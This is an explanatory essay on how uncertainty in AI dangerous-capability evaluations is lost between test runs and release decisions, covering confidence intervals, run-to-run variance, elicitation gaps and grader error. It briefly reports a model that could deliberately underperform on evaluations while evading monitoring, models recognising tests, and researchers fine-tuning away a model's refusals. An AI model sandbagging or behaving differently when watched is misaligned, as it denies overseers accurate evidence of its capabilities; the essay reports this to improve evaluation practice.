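# How uncertainty disappears between evaluation runs and deployment decisions

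## What happens between a dangerous capability test and a release decision?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. Companies run them before release, sometimes with outside specialists, and act on the results under a safety framework, a written policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Under such a policy, a test result can determine whether a company sells a model to the general public or only to vetted customers.

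In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Musheno calls a skill dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An impressive skill may not meet that definition. For example, reciting a virology textbook weakens no constraint because anyone can borrow the book, whereas working out why a particular virus culture keeps dying might weaken one.

Companies sometimes act on the uncertainty in test results. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues put it, testing "could not rule out" that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. The people who make release decisions can only respond to such uncertainty if they are told about it, and test results reach them through a series of documents, most of them shorter than the last.

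### The main forms of test

Evaluators use four main forms of test, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model, released with two different sets of safeguards) has examples of most of them. The simplest is a question set, such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which is multiple-choice and includes some questions with images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. An agent task gives the model tools and a goal, and the model works through many steps alone. In two long virology tasks, Anthropic had the model design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. It scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable.

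In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model and then rate it. Anthropic's reviewers used a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight that few experts in the world could supply). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task by comparing those who have its help with those who do not. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, cites a controlled trial of AI assistance in bioweapons acquisition and planning from Anthropic's report on Claude 4. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also ran a tabletop exercise that looks similar, in which PhD biologists and experts in using language models had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered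 crop disease. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so there was no unaided group to check this opinion against.

### Six stages from run to announcement

A result usually passes through six stages on its way to the public.

| Stage | Who writes it | Who reads it | What shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Evaluation team or outside testers | The same people | Hours of model output become one score per attempt |
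| Aggregate score | Evaluation team | Safety staff and the report's writers | Many attempts become an average |
| Model report | Several company teams, with outside testers | Researchers, regulators, rival companies | Prompts, number of runs, disputes among graders |
| Threshold decision | A responsible officer or executives | Launch staff, then the public | Mixed evidence becomes "above" or "below" |
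| Executive summary | The company | People who will not read the full report | The grounds for confidence or doubt |
| Public statement | Communications and product staff | Customers, journalists, the public | Nearly all detail about testing |

A run is one pass of a model through a test, and the same model can score differently from one run to the next. Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave Mythos 5.1 a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, then had it predict the scores of unseen sequences and design new ones that would score highly. The model made eight attempts, but Anthropic's chart of the design scores omits any run that scored below the median human participant, so readers can work out how many runs are missing but not how low they scored.

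The evaluation team then summarizes the eight attempts with one number, which someone has to choose. Anthropic bases its thresholds for this test on the model's mean score, compared with the scores of 57 human participants. On the prediction half of the task, the model passed the 90th percentile of human scores, and one of its runs beat the highest human score. The mean describes what a single attempt will typically produce, but someone who can try eight times and tell which result is best will care more about the maximum.

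The model report, which companies call a system card or model card, gathers many such numbers in one place. McCaslin and colleagues describe in-house teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure, and reports that frequently omit basic details of method. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. The Mythos 5.1 card does offer some explanation on biology, where Anthropic lists the weaknesses that in its judgement keep the model below its higher biological threshold, including poor strategic judgement and a shortage of new ideas. But Anthropic discloses some of its doubt in a separate company-wide risk report, published on a different schedule. The limitations section of that *Risk Report* (2026) includes the possibility that evaluation awareness,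 a model's recognition that it is being tested, is more prevalent than the company believes.

The developer then decides whether the model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model reaches CB-1, and treated Mythos 5.1 as if it did. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2. Sometimes one official makes the decision. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an essay on how system cards turn tests into institutional judgements, describes a case in which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer determined which safeguards were appropriate. A yes-or-no verdict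 doesn't show how close the decision was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the successor model also stays below CB-2, but wanted clarity on "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

Many readers stop at the executive summary. In the body of the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic wrote that the model's capabilities "may cross" the CB-1 threshold, but in the summary it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". On CB-2, Anthropic kept "some uncertainty" in the summary but left out the reasons for it. One reason is that the red-teamers tested a variant with its harmlessness safeguards removed, and Anthropic suspects that this variant's scientific weaknesses are somewhat worse than the released model's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens with only the verdicts. The company treats the models as High capability in cybersecurity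 and in biological and chemical risk, and as below High in AI self-improvement.

The public statement comes last. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with speed, price, and feats of engineering and physics. It covers misuse in a couple of sentences, explaining that strong safeguards on Fable allow the company to offer it to everyone. Summaries by outside groups can compress the results further. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison across developers, reduces one firm's verdict on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to a remark that it "remains below the alert threshold".

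Public statements can also preserve uncertainty. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model meets the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability, without giving a score or an interval. But it also discloses that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This bears directly on how far anyone should trust a low score.

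These steps do not always happen in this order. OpenAI discussed Astra's cyber capabilities publicly before launch and promised further details of its testing in the system card. The card opened with the safety overview, which served as both the summary and the public statement (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI was still adding to the card at the end of September.

### Four sources of uncertainty

A test contains only some of the questions its makers could have written, and a different selection would have produced a different score. The fewer items a test has, the more its score depends on luck, so McCaslin and colleagues want every report to state the number of items. Anthropic's agent evaluation in virology, for example, has two tasks.

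Run-to-run variance is how much a score changes when the same model repeats the same test in the same setup. In another Anthropic test, the model designs DNA fragments meant to get past gene-synthesis companies' order screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, and in a single attempt, so the result would have been zero if that attempt had failed.

Testers may also fail to get a model's best performance. Elicitation is their effort to do so, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the score they obtained and the score that better elicitation would obtain. Anthropic calls drawing the most scientific help out of a model "a challenging and error-prone process", even for experienced researchers. The split among the chemists may be an example, since one expert's failure to get anything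 useful from a model that two colleagues rate highly could be due to the prompts as easily as the model. Refusals also lower scores, so Anthropic ran several tests on the variant without safeguards, but even this variant occasionally refused or underperformed. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and better prompting may not close the gap if a model behaves differently in a test.

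The fourth source is validity, meaning whether the test measures the real-world danger at all. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA-fragment test because it doubts that a good score shows the designs would work biologically. The automatic grading may reject valid approaches and pass solutions that would not produce a functional virus. Because these errors can make a model look either less or more capable than it is, a company cannot fix them by adding a safety margin in one direction.

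A confidence interval normally covers only the first two sources, the choice of questions and the variation between runs. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The true value here is the average score the model would get over all such questions in the same setup. For the VCT, Anthropic used a bootstrap, in which a program redraws the collected scores at random many times, averages each redraw, and reports the range where most of the averages fall. The width of that range depends on how much the collected scores varied. The prompts, tools and grading rules stayed the same, so the range doesn't show how the scores would have differed with other prompts, tools or rules.

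Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly but would have answered 70 with better tools. The 95% confidence interval for its score is about 40% to 60%. Another thousand questions with the same tools would narrow the interval and leave 70% further outside it.

An interval can cover uncertainty from both the runs and the selection of questions, but readers need to check whether it does. If the program resamples only the runs, it treats the questions as fixed, and the interval leaves out the uncertainty from selecting them. Anthropic does not specify in its VCT caption whether it resampled runs, questions, or both.

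A score can also be reported with an interval when the decision rests mainly on other evidence. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98 on its index of general capability, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The index helps the company judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. But when Anthropic assessed whether the model could replace its own researchers, the most significant factor was a staff judgement that has no interval. Staff had used the model in their daily work and found that it was not close to replacing them.

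### When a shorter account loses something that matters

Every stage has to leave things out, and a launch post that reproduced the test logs would not help readers. A summary becomes harmful when it omits information that might change a reader's decision. Two recent proposals for evaluation reports rest on a similar idea. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) proposes a record that ties one limited claim to one decision and states how the limits of the evidence affect the action. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would have evaluators name the decisions a result informs, the outcomes that would trigger each action, and the uses readers should avoid.

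Omitting some uncertainties does little harm. When Anthropic updated its version of the VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Both still score more than twice the expert average, and no safeguard depends on which model scores higher.

The score of 0.81 on the first virology task is closer to its threshold, which is 0.80. Anthropic's caption for the chart mentions no uncertainty interval, and a repeat of the test could plausibly give a score below the threshold. That would not have changed Anthropic's decision, because the company already treated earlier, weaker models as CB-1 and would have applied the same safeguards anyway. But if a company planned to remove safeguards from a model because it had scored 0.79, the missing interval could be the most important fact about the test.

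Omitting the reasons for uncertainty matters more for CB-2. The red-teamers probably used a weaker variant than the released model, which is a reason to want another round of testing before accepting that the model falls short of the threshold. Readers who see only "some uncertainty" cannot know whether the tests are more likely to have understated or overstated the model's capability. Anthropic can respond that it saw analogous weaknesses in the released model and extended its safeguards regardless, but both the problem and this response appear only in the full card.

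The "might decide differently" test needs a particular reader and a particular decision, because somebody might care about almost any omitted detail. A company choosing safeguards loses nothing when "may cross" becomes "has", but a forecaster trying to date the arrival of CB-1 capabilities loses useful information. The loss matters whether it leads to too much caution or too little, and McCaslin and colleagues want evaluation reports to help governments avoid both.

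A company sometimes has good security reasons to withhold from the public a detail that would pass this test, such as the content of a question about a pathogen. In these cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company give the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

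## How uncertain is a single evaluation score?

Many dangerous capability tests measure the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. A company that compares this score with a threshold wants to know p, the unknown rate at which the model would answer questions of that kind correctly in general. The score is exact for the questions asked, but it is only an estimate of p. The standard error is the typical distance between the score and p that sampling alone would cause.

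### An interval for a share of correct answers

Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that the average score over all such questions is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above this average and occurs with probability p. A wrong answer lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance of one answer, meaning its average squared distance from the average, is therefore

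p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent answers add up, so the total of n answers has a variance of n × p(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a share divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Nobody knows p, so evaluators substitute the observed share. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal curve, and 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The usual 95% interval is therefore the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller (2024) recommends this formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic article, and asks researchers to print the standard error beneath every score.

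In an invented example, a model gets 23 of 33 questions right on a virology test, or 70%, and the company's policy requires stronger safeguards at 80%. The standard error is √(0.697 × 0.303 / 33), or 8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 85% and includes the threshold. Even a model whose true rate was exactly 80% would get 23 or fewer right about one time in nine.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. At a score of 70%, the interval excludes 80% only if the test has more than 80 questions. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side of the score takes about 320.

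The same problem arises when a high score is the reassuring one. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describe a model that scores 82% when deployment requires 80%. Without an interval, nobody can tell whether it has really passed. They also imagine a danger threshold of 25% and ask whether anyone would consider 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. They want companies to base such decisions on probabilities rather than on whether a single score crosses a threshold.

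### Why small tests need a different formula

The normal formula uses the observed share twice, as the centre of the interval and as a substitute for p in the standard error. On a small test, the substitution can fail badly. If a model gets 20 questions out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, as if 20 questions could prove that the model never fails. (A model that gets everything wrong has the same problem at 0%.) For 19 out of 20, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15. (CLT stands for central limit theorem.)

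They then simulated 80,000 tests to find out how often the intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The normal formula's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, the kind Anthropic gives for its virology question set, also fell short of 95% on small tests.

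For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval avoids the substitution. It contains every candidate value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from the candidate itself. Writing s for the observed share and z for 1.96, the ends of the interval are

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

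The Wilson interval for 23 out of 33 is about 53% to 83%. It includes the 80% threshold because a true rate of 80% implies a standard error of 7 points, and the observed share is only about 1.5 standard errors below 80%. For 20 out of 20, the interval is 84% to 100%, which is much more sensible than the single value 100%.

They also recommend a Bayesian method. The evaluator starts with a prior, which describes how likely each value of p was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every value was equally likely beforehand, then after S correct answers out of n the updated belief is a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. This method also directly gives the probability a company cares about. In the invented example, there is about a 6% chance that the true rate exceeds 80%.

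That 6% depends on the prior, the usual objection to Bayesian methods. To test how much this matters, Bowyer and colleagues kept the even prior but simulated models that were mostly very good or mostly very bad. The Bayesian intervals still generally contained the true value at least as often as the normal formula's did.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their paper's title suggests. Miller recommends the normal formula for tests with many questions, and they accept it for tests with thousands. They don't give a minimum size, because the size at which the formula becomes safe depends on the test. They argue for switching anyway because the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse on large tests, which seems right. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a proposed reporting standard for software-engineering tests, already makes Wilson's interval the default for pass-or-fail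 results.

But a better formula can't make a small test precise. In the invented example, it moves the ends of the interval by a point or two, and the interval remains about 30 points wide. The choice of formula matters most when a score is close to 0% or 100%.

### Question choice and answer randomness

Miller separates the luck of the questions from the luck of the answers by writing the score on each question as x + ε. Here x is the average score the model would get on that question over many attempts, and ε is the luck of one attempt. The variance of the whole test score is then

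(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n,

where Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model, and E[σ²] is the average randomness of its answers to a given question. With one answer per question, the ordinary standard error covers both.

An evaluator can reduce the randomness in a model's answers by asking each question K times and averaging the results. This divides E[σ²] by K but does not change Var(x). Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and asking six times cuts it by five ninths. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, because Var(x) remains however many times each question is asked.

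Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, can remove the randomness in its answers with less computation than repeating questions, but Miller advises against it. On a set of true-or-false questions with the same even spread of difficulty, a model at temperature zero should always give its likelier answer. It would then always pass a question it used to get right 60% of the time and always fail one it used to get right 40% of the time. The answer randomness disappears, but Var(x) triples to 1/4, so the total variance is unchanged and repetition can no longer reduce any of it. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% in another of Miller's examples.

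If the model answers with a single token (a word or piece of a word) and does no reasoning first, the evaluator can use the probability the model gave to the right answer as the score. This removes the randomness from sampling an answer without changing how the model behaves. It won't work for the long agent tasks on which many capability judgements now depend.

### Related questions and comparisons between models

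All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Many tests break that assumption, for example by asking several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get most of them wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions would. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when the model tends to do well or badly on both.

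Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in many languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The size of the correction is hard to guess, so evaluators have to calculate it.

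A biology test with several questions about each laboratory protocol would have the same structure. Suppose the 33 questions in the invented example came in 11 groups of three, and the model always got all three questions in a group right or all three wrong. The test would contain only 11 independent results, and the standard error for a score near 70% would be about 14 points, not 8. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small tests Miller's correction still gives intervals that are too narrow. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups contained the true value as often as they should.

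Comparisons between models can be much more precise than the separate scores. If two models take the same test, an evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of those differences. Hard questions tend to be hard for both, so much of the variation from question choice cancels out. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance by half. (Miller's article prints a third, because of an arithmetic slip.)

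Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how large a gap between two models must be to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If both models score around 50% and an evaluator compares only their totals, the gap must be about 11 percentage points. Comparing the models question by question lowers that to about 8, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

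Pairing would help a company decide whether a new model is more capable than a predecessor that already has safeguards. It can't help with a fixed threshold such as 80%, because a threshold has no question-by-question results to subtract. Even paired comparisons need long tests if the gap is small. Under the assumptions of Miller's example, a test needs about 730 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. (The article's own figure, 969, carries over the slip.)

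### Run-to-run variance in agent tasks

In an agent task, each step depends on the ones before it. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists four sources of variation: the sampling of the model's words, the hardware, the task environment and the evaluation procedure.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three models with two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools, at two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation, a measure of how far a run typically falls from the average, was 1.5 points. A company that ran a test ten times and published its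 favourite result could therefore move the score by several points without changing the model.

Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one pair, both runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to a particular file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

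Results on individual tasks vary much more than the total score, because good and bad luck partly cancel out over 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Less of the luck would cancel out on a shorter test, so if a cyber test with 20 tasks had the same randomness per task, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would become about 7.5.

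Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make agents repeatable in practice. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work and which requests they process together, and a tiny difference can change a word in the output. Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation at temperature zero as at normal settings. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, compared two setups at temperature zero that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should have matched, but on 113 of 980 tasks, one passed and the other failed.

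Scores for more recent models also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), another web-development benchmark, reports three full runs for several models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the gap between Sonnet's and Opus's grades was 0.001, far too small to rank them.

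The computers that run the test can also shift the score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different limits on memory and processing power, keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

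Part of the Terminal-Bench increase came from fewer crashes, as infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. But once the limits passed about three times the recommended resources, success rose faster than errors fell. The extra memory let the agent install large software packages and run demanding programs, which changed what the test measured. Anthropic also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, possibly because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure this.

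Repeating a test does not expose the error from a tight memory limit, because the limit affects every run in the same direction. Ten runs can agree closely on a score that is too low. In a dangerous capability test, that error makes the model look safer than it is. An ordinary confidence interval does not account for this error. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to reset the time, memory and processor limits in version 4.0.

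Automated graders, language models that mark other models' work, add another source of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three of them judge whether 141 model responses were safe. Messing varied the wording of the instructions and the temperature, and repeated every combination eight times. Disagreement between graders about individual responses accounted for 44% of the total variance, compared with about 4% for the wording. Most responses were easy to judge, and nearly all the disagreement was about a few borderline ones.

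An interval that ignores error from the grader becomes less trustworthy as the test grows. More items narrow the interval, but the error from relying on one grader stays the same size, so the interval closes in on the wrong value. In Messing's safety example, intervals that ignored the choice of grader and wording contained the true value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that accounted for it. Using three graders and three wordings roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost.

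These measurements come from coding tasks and a general safety benchmark, so they don't show how much scores vary on biological or cyberattack evaluations, where tasks are often fewer and grading may require more judgement. But they show that a single run is weak evidence about small differences. At the median level of variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about 9 runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Some benchmarks now require repeated trials. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard accepts only entries with at least five trials per task.

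### Many runs on few tasks

Repeating a test is often easier than adding questions, since an expert may have to write each new question and check the grading. But repetition reduces only the randomness in the answers. The table applies Miller's formula to an invented test whose questions have an even spread of difficulty and an average score of 50%.

| Questions | Answers per question | Total answers | Standard error |
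|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 33 | 8.7 points |
| 33 | 10 | 330 | 5.5 points |
| 33 | 100 | 3,300 | 5.1 points |
| 330 | 1 | 330 | 2.8 points |

With 33 questions and 10 answers to each, the standard error is 5.5 points. Collecting 100 answers per question instead would barely reduce it, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the choice of questions. Spreading the same 330 answers over 330 questions, one answer each, would halve the standard error. Putting n = 330 into the ordinary formula for the 33-question evaluation would wrongly give 2.8 points, because it would treat ten answers to the same question as answers to ten independent questions.

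Wang gives an extreme example in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. Every repeat will produce the same scores, so the run-to-run variance is zero. But a different set of 100 questions could easily have reversed the order, since each score has a standard error of about 5 points. Wang criticises the original Terminal-Bench paper for basing its confidence intervals on repeated runs alone, when the benchmark had fewer than 100 tasks. *EvoWeb* acknowledges that its own figures leave out the uncertainty from the choice of its 32 applications.

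Whether the omission matters depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions like them. Repeated runs are enough to estimate benchmark accuracy precisely. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval, and NIST's summary of the paper, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

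A company deciding about safeguards will usually need generalized accuracy, because an attacker is not restricted to the tasks in the test. But if the test covered every pathogen the company was worried about, the choice of tasks would add no uncertainty. Wang also points out that nobody would demand a larger sample from a model that had solved an important open problem. Similarly, one real success on a very dangerous task can show that the capability exists, though it is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed.

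In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) made 584 runs in which coding agents tried to improve a program that predicts late flights. In the main experiment, they ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Results from identical runs of a typical pairing varied more than the averages of the six pairings differed, and they estimate that reliably telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Although hundreds of runs had measured performance on one year's data quite precisely, only a third of the improvement remained when they scored the finished programs on flights from the following year.

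Statistical models can make estimates from a small number of tasks more precise. Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical models, which estimate performance on related groups of tasks together, so that a low score in one group also lowers the estimate for similar groups. They designed their framework for cases with fewer than 20 data points, partly because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The gain in precision depends on the groups being alike, which is hard to check when there are few of them. A thousand runs of Anthropic's two-task virology evaluation would measure the model's average score on those tasks very precisely, but would provide almost no evidence about how it would do on a third task.

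## How far can a test score fall short of what a model can do?

Running a test many times also can't reveal how the model would have scored with a better prompt, better tools or more time. Take again a model that answers 50% of questions correctly in the tester's setup but would answer 70% in a better one. As an estimate of that 70%, the tester's score has a typical error of

√(gap² + SE²),

where the gap is 20 points and SE is the standard error. With 100 independent questions, the standard error is 5 points and the typical error is 20.6. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is only 0.5, but the typical error is still 20.0. More data does nothing to the elicitation gap.

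Weak elicitation can only make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is, because an attacker with the same resources can copy the tester's setup or improve on it. Other faults can raise a score, for example if the model saw the answers in training, but testers can't count on these to offset the underestimate.

The size of the gap depends on whose effort is used to define what the model can do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind recommends that testers put in as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. It also accepts that testers could always find some way to improve the score, so there is no clear point at which they have done enough.

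### Prompts, scaffolds and tools

METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured some of these effects in OpenAI's GPT-4. It ran a series of agents on 195 tasks, mostly programming and reasoning problems, none of which it had used to develop the agents. With a simple scaffold, the raw model solved 5% of the tasks. A later version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, solved 30% with the same scaffold.

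METR then tried to raise that score by adding tools for browsing, file editing and vision, and by having the agent propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that large gains are hard to find once a developer has trained a model competently for agent work. But it tried only some of the known techniques, on models from 2023, and could fine-tune them only through OpenAI's public interface. It is easier to lose performance, as two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

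A tester who reads the failed runs can often tell which failures better elicitation would fix. In guidelines published alongside the experiment, METR (2024) sorts failures into three kinds. Spurious failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left, have little to do with ability. A small fix would remove them on almost any task. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs fall in between, because a fix for one task may cause trouble on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes on short tasks but run out of tokens on long ones.

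Under these guidelines, the evaluator improves the agent on a set of development tasks and then runs it on separate test tasks. If a spurious failure appears in the final test, the evaluator either fixes it and reruns the task or counts the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. METR described the scheme as informed guesswork and had not checked whether failures divide into real and spurious ones in this way.

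Keeping the two sets of tasks apart prevents overfitting, in which testers tune a prompt to particular questions and get a score that won't carry over to others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from a group of ten governments, including the EU's, suggests using 70 to 80% of a test's questions for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. On a short test, this leaves few questions for the final score. The 33-question virology test described earlier would have only 7 to 10, and the standard error of a score near 70% would grow from 8 points to between 14 and 17. The tester would reduce bias but add noise. The network offers these percentages as a rule of thumb, and a very large test can use a smaller share of its questions for tuning.

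The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) standardised its elicitation experiments because it found current methods "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks". Ordinary mistakes can also make scores wrong. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, nearly three weeks later because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

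### Refusals and fine-tuning

Most tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a capable model can score zero. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025 for anyone to download and modify. The released version scored 0 on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). After OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model, it beat the human expert baseline on the same questions.

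They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for behaviour the trainer wants, to make gpt-oss comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, with little effect on its general abilities. They then used specialist data to train it to research biology questions with a web browser. Because the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, they had another model, o3, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. It still did worse than human experts at this task.

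The score of 0 was therefore almost useless as evidence about ability. The weakness on protocols is much better evidence because it remained after a serious attempt to remove it. A reader who saw only the original scores could not have told them apart. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, asked the company to report which failures were refusals and which came from a lack of ability.

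Testing with fine-tuning matters most for models that users can retrain themselves, such as gpt-oss. A company that keeps its model on its own servers might reasonably test without fine-tuning, but it is then assuming that nobody will steal the model.

### Computing budget and number of attempts

An agent stops when it uses up its token budget, and the test records a failure even if the agent was close to a solution. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured the effect of this limit. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public tests, with budgets well above the usual ones. When an agent's working memory filled up, the software replaced earlier steps with a summary. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, and each model attempted every task ten times. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether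 each answer was correct.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
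| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

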